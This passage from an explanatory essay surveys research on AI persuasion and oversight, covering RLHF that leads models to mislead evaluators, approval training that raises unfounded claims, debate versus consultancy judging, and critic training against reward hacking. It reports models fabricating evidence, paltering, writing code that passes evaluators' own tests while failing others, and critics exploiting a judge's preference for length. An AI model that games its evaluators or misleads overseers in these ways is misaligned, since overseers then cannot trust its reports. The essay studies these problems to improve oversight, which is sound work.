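The models didn't have to invent evidence to do well, since Wei and colleagues found that logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward didn't distinguish between invented evidence and logical arguments. Combining instructions about acceptable strategies with penalties for unacceptable ones gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty.

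Not all of the invented evidence was deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, versions from later in the training were worse at recognising the same fabrications. Such training may therefore make a model more convincing but less able to tell what the evidence supports. If an overseer asked such a model whether its report was accurate, it might give a sincere but wrong answer.

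Rewarding approval has a similar effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. Unfounded positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases where the models had no way to know whether the claim was true, and from 11.8% to 67.9% of cases where they knew it was false.

Neither study tests whether skill at honest argument carries over to dishonest argument, because the training in both rewarded dishonesty. They do show that an experiment on honest training can't just reward a system whenever specialists accept its papers, because the specialists may miss some of its tricks.

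### The missing experiment

To test whether honest training makes a model better at misleading, a developer could start with three copies of a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse requests. The first gets no further training. The second learns to analyse experiments like the test of the code-writing method, and earns a reward for reaching the right conclusion. The third gets the same training and also writes reports for sceptical specialists. It earns a reward if they accept a correct conclusion and would still accept it after seeing every log and discarded analysis.

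The developer would then give all three copies new experiments with known answers, and tell each copy to convince readers of a conclusion that is true in half the cases and false in the rest. Readers would have the same time and access to the data for every copy's reports. The developer would count how often each copy declined to argue for the false conclusion or corrected it, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did, and score the remaining attempts separately.

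The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes. Each figure is the share of readers who accept the report's conclusion.

| Training | True conclusions | False conclusions, if the skill carries over | False conclusions, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Analysis only | 65% | 33% | 33% |
| Analysis and honest reports | 80% | 48% | 33% |

The developer needs the copy that learned only analysis to tell whether practice at honest argument made the last copy more misleading or whether that copy had just learned more about experiments. Telling 48% from 33% reliably would take about 165 readers for each of these two copies, if each reader judged one report. Hiring that many specialists in code security would be expensive, so the developer could use AI readers for most of the work and have people check a sample of the results.

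Honest training could also make a copy worse at misleading by giving it a habit of mentioning every flaw. A low score would then not prove that the copy lacked the ability, because a little more training might break the habit. To check, the developer could train each copy on a few dozen misleading reports and test it again. If the copy trained in honest argument learned to mislead from far fewer examples than the copy trained only in analysis, its honest training would have taught it much of the skill.

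## Persuading evaluators who can check the work

Most participants in the persuasion experiments had a few minutes, little expertise and no data to examine. An overseer may be an expert with several days and the complete record. She also has reason to doubt the report, because the system that wrote it may gain from her approval.

Expertise helps an evaluator notice a missing control, but it isn't enough, since spin slightly swayed even clinicians who run cancer trials. With the raw data she can recompute the figures, and with a log of every run she can see how many tests the system had to choose from. She will use any of these only if she has time and enough doubt to think of checking.

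| | Survey participant | Peer reviewer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Usually little | High, but often in a neighbouring topic | High in AI, perhaps less in the task itself |
| Access to raw results | None | Sometimes code and data | Potentially every log |
| Power to rerun | None | Seldom in practice | Yes, given time and computing power |
| What the claims concern | The world | The world | The world and the system that makes the claims |

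Peer reviewers check less than outsiders might assume. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A weak paper can therefore get in by luck, especially if its author submits many papers.

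The last row of the table matters most for AI systems. To check the report's claim that the training method reduces security holes, another team can train a model with it and count the holes. To check the claim that the system tested only three sets of tasks, the team can read the system's logs. But neither a rerun nor a log will settle the system's claim that it didn't write the report to get its own method adopted, because logs record what a system did and not why.

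### Training a model to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they rated highly. If raters approve some wrong answers, the training also rewards whatever made those answers look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this can happen without anyone intending it. They used two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. During training, automatic scores stood in for human ratings. For the stories, the researchers tried one score based on people's general preferences among chatbot answers and another based on judgements of arguments about such stories. For the programs, the score depended on whether the program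 passed the two simplest tests.

People then judged work the models had produced before and after the training. For the stories, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could read the story as they did so. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each and could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct decisions.

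| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They had everything they needed to check the answer except enough time. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people take about 15 minutes to read.

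The programming students also checked less than they could have. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full test set had about 34 per problem. After the training, the model had in effect learned which checks people make, as it wrote more programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others. Its code was also harder to read.

The training may have been unrealistic, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs could explain much of the result. According to their blog post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the model that scored answers never saw the story, and the code cut each story to 482 tokens, so in most cases the model being trained couldn't have known the answer. It could then only guess and argue well for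 its guess.

When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose along with the score. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was lower but didn't fall during training, so the cuts may not be the whole explanation. The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the scoring model to imitate people with no time to read it.

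This dispute is about how the models came to argue so well for wrong answers, and it doesn't change the finding that evaluators made mistakes. The study is good evidence that readers with three minutes can be much worse at catching a model's errors after the model has had such training, but poor evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. Later work supports the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit*, training for user satisfaction raised the share of top ratings above 80% and made paltering more common.

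### One persuader or two

If a reader can't check everything, a second AI system might tell her where to look. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The head of research with her eight-page report is also in this position.

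*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) compared the two methods on questions about science fiction stories. The models could read the stories but the judges couldn't, and a tool checked whether each passage the models quoted was genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

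The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants did.

The result for consultants follows from how accuracy is calculated. Each consultant argued for the right answer half the time, so a judge's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers she accepts and the share of wrong answers she rejects. The numbers here are invented.

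| Consultant | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Irresistible | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Khan and colleagues observed that a consultant gains more from being persuasive when it is wrong. They suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so practice helped them more with incorrect ones. A consultant that could persuade the judge of any answer would not help her find the correct one, because she would agree with it whether it was right or wrong.

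In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so the judge's accuracy depends on the gap between them. The researchers measured this gap with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the correct answer than when it defends the wrong one, the correct side should beat an equally skilled opponent 64% of the time. A 200-point gap should raise that to 76%. The gap grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall.

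Skill may help the debater with the correct answer more than it helps the opponent, because the story contains better evidence for the correct answer. The most common cause of error in the debates was a weak case from the debater with the correct answer, usually because it chose poor quotes. A more skilful debater would find better ones.

Consultancy judges usually went wrong because they failed to get the consultant to reveal the key passages. This suggests that direct questions only partly protect against paltering, since a reader has to know what to ask. In the invented case, a second system with the same results could write, "Page seven shows no change on the other two sets," and the head of research could confirm that in a few seconds.

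Verified quotes were essential to this experiment. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story that fits that answer. So their results apply to judges who can trust the evidence both sides cite.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Debate was clearly better than a judge answering alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and judges who could read the text themselves did better than those who relied on debate. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

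Consultancy may seem an unfairly weak comparison, because a real assistant doesn't argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes criticism of the comparison. The 2024 study also let the consultant choose its side, and it then convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second model argued against that choice, the judge did slightly worse if the choice was right but much better if it was wrong.

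### What debate has achieved since

In later experiments, people also judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a lone persuader. The margin was similar, at 9 or 10 percentage points, although these judges were less accurate overall than those who answered the story questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

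*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

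The contrast between debate and consultancy is less certain than it looks. The published percentages imply only 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly -6 to 24 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6% was only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

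Independent voting looked more promising. The accuracy of the judges' majority vote rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Having the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy. A company could imitate independent voting cheaply by asking several reviewers for their verdicts before they talk to one another.

AI judges gained less consistently. When no belief was planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Consultancy, in which a single persuader addresses the judge, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. The judge started with mostly correct answers, and the persuader convinced it to abandon some of them.

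These experiments used debate only to reach a verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also used it to train a model. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged each solution by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a copy of the solver criticised the solution and earned the remaining share.

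Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Wen and colleagues reported the same pattern, but this experiment used problems with known answers and no truncated stories. With a critic, accuracy didn't decline. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by training without an answer key, or about 45%.

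The critic could mislead the judge too. In early experiments the judge favoured length, so the critic's critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but could also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers think a trained critic will probably exploit the judge unless someone restricts it. Adding a critic is therefore useful only if the contest rewards finding real faults.

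### Papers for readers who know the answer

Kirgis and colleagues studied whole papers and some of the best-informed readers possible, whereas a debate judge sees only a few hundred words about one question. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in data. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 worth of model use and a further budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a NeurIPS submission.

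The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem, including server crashes. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that went far beyond the experiments. For example, one agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed.

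The writing was poor too. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important." The agents tried to anticipate objections by having an AI reviewer criticise their drafts repeatedly. It never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than running better experiments. The AI reviewer objected to "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" in one paper.

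These rejections suggest that convincing experts takes more than skill with words. Clearer prose would have made the faults easier to see, and the agents needed better experiments to fix them. The rejections also show that a system can be useful in research well before it can convince specialists of anything new, which weakens the link between usefulness and persuasion, at least for engineering.

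They are much weaker evidence about misleading. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented their main results, and the agents usually replaced attractive claims with negative ones. Nobody knows how the same reviewers would have fared against an agent that was trying to fool them. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own preferred approach. (A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.)

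Few readers know as much about a paper as someone who has spent months on the same question. At the other extreme, *BadScientist* reports that AI reviewers have accepted fabricated papers.

### Proofs and measured results

Some research can succeed even if nobody finds its author persuasive. In October 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician who distrusts the model can run the checker herself, and confident wording will not help a proof with a gap pass.

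She still has to read the formal statement to make sure the computer checked the theorem the manuscript announces. An author could prove a result about a special case and describe it as if it were general. But comparing the formal statement with the manuscript's claim is far easier than checking a long proof. The computer check also doesn't show whether the theorem is important, and it doesn't help with the manuscripts that lack a formal proof. OpenAI says those manuscripts could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

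Experiments can't give such certainty, but evaluators can score some of them by outcome. In August 2026, Anthropic used measured results to judge its automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that work on making AI systems behave as intended. In one such experiment that Kirgis and colleagues list, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and were scored on how well the trained model performed. An agent that found a good method would outscore one that found a bad method, even if the second agent wrote a much better report.

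A score is unreliable, however, if the test behind it misses errors. Wen and colleagues' programs passed the two simplest tests, but the longer list of tests showed that they were often wrong. The security scanner in the invented case also has a blind spot. Someone has to decide whether the test is good enough, and that person will often rely on a written argument.

### What remains to be taken on trust

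People who expect checking to make persuasion less important have a good case. Each verified quote, proof or rerun leaves the reader with less to take on trust. Checking is also getting easier. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI agents can reproduce published studies far better than they could two years ago. The head of research might soon have an independent agent repeat all three tests overnight, then read the report mainly as a list of things to confirm.

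Even a few random checks can expose a report that contains many false statements. Suppose a report makes 150 claims and an evaluator checks 15 at random. If 30 of the claims are false, she has a 97% chance of finding at least one, but if only three are false, her chance is 27%. Spot checks won't expose paltering, though, because each claim is true.

The opposing view is that evaluators will always depend on written reports for what they can't check. Researchers can automatically score only tasks whose success they can define in advance. The agents' two rejected papers failed mostly on other things, such as the choice of data and what the results meant. A report also influences which checks a reader thinks of. If it dwells on leaked test problems, she may spend her afternoon checking for leaks and never question the scanner.

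Both sides can be right about different parts of one decision. The head of research can have someone repeat the measurement that security holes fell from 12% to 7%. But she has to use her judgement to decide whether the tasks that improved resemble the programs her customers write, and whether the method will still work on a much larger model. She could ask a second system to argue against the report on those points. With language models as judges, though, debate helped most when the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, and she might already have all the evidence.
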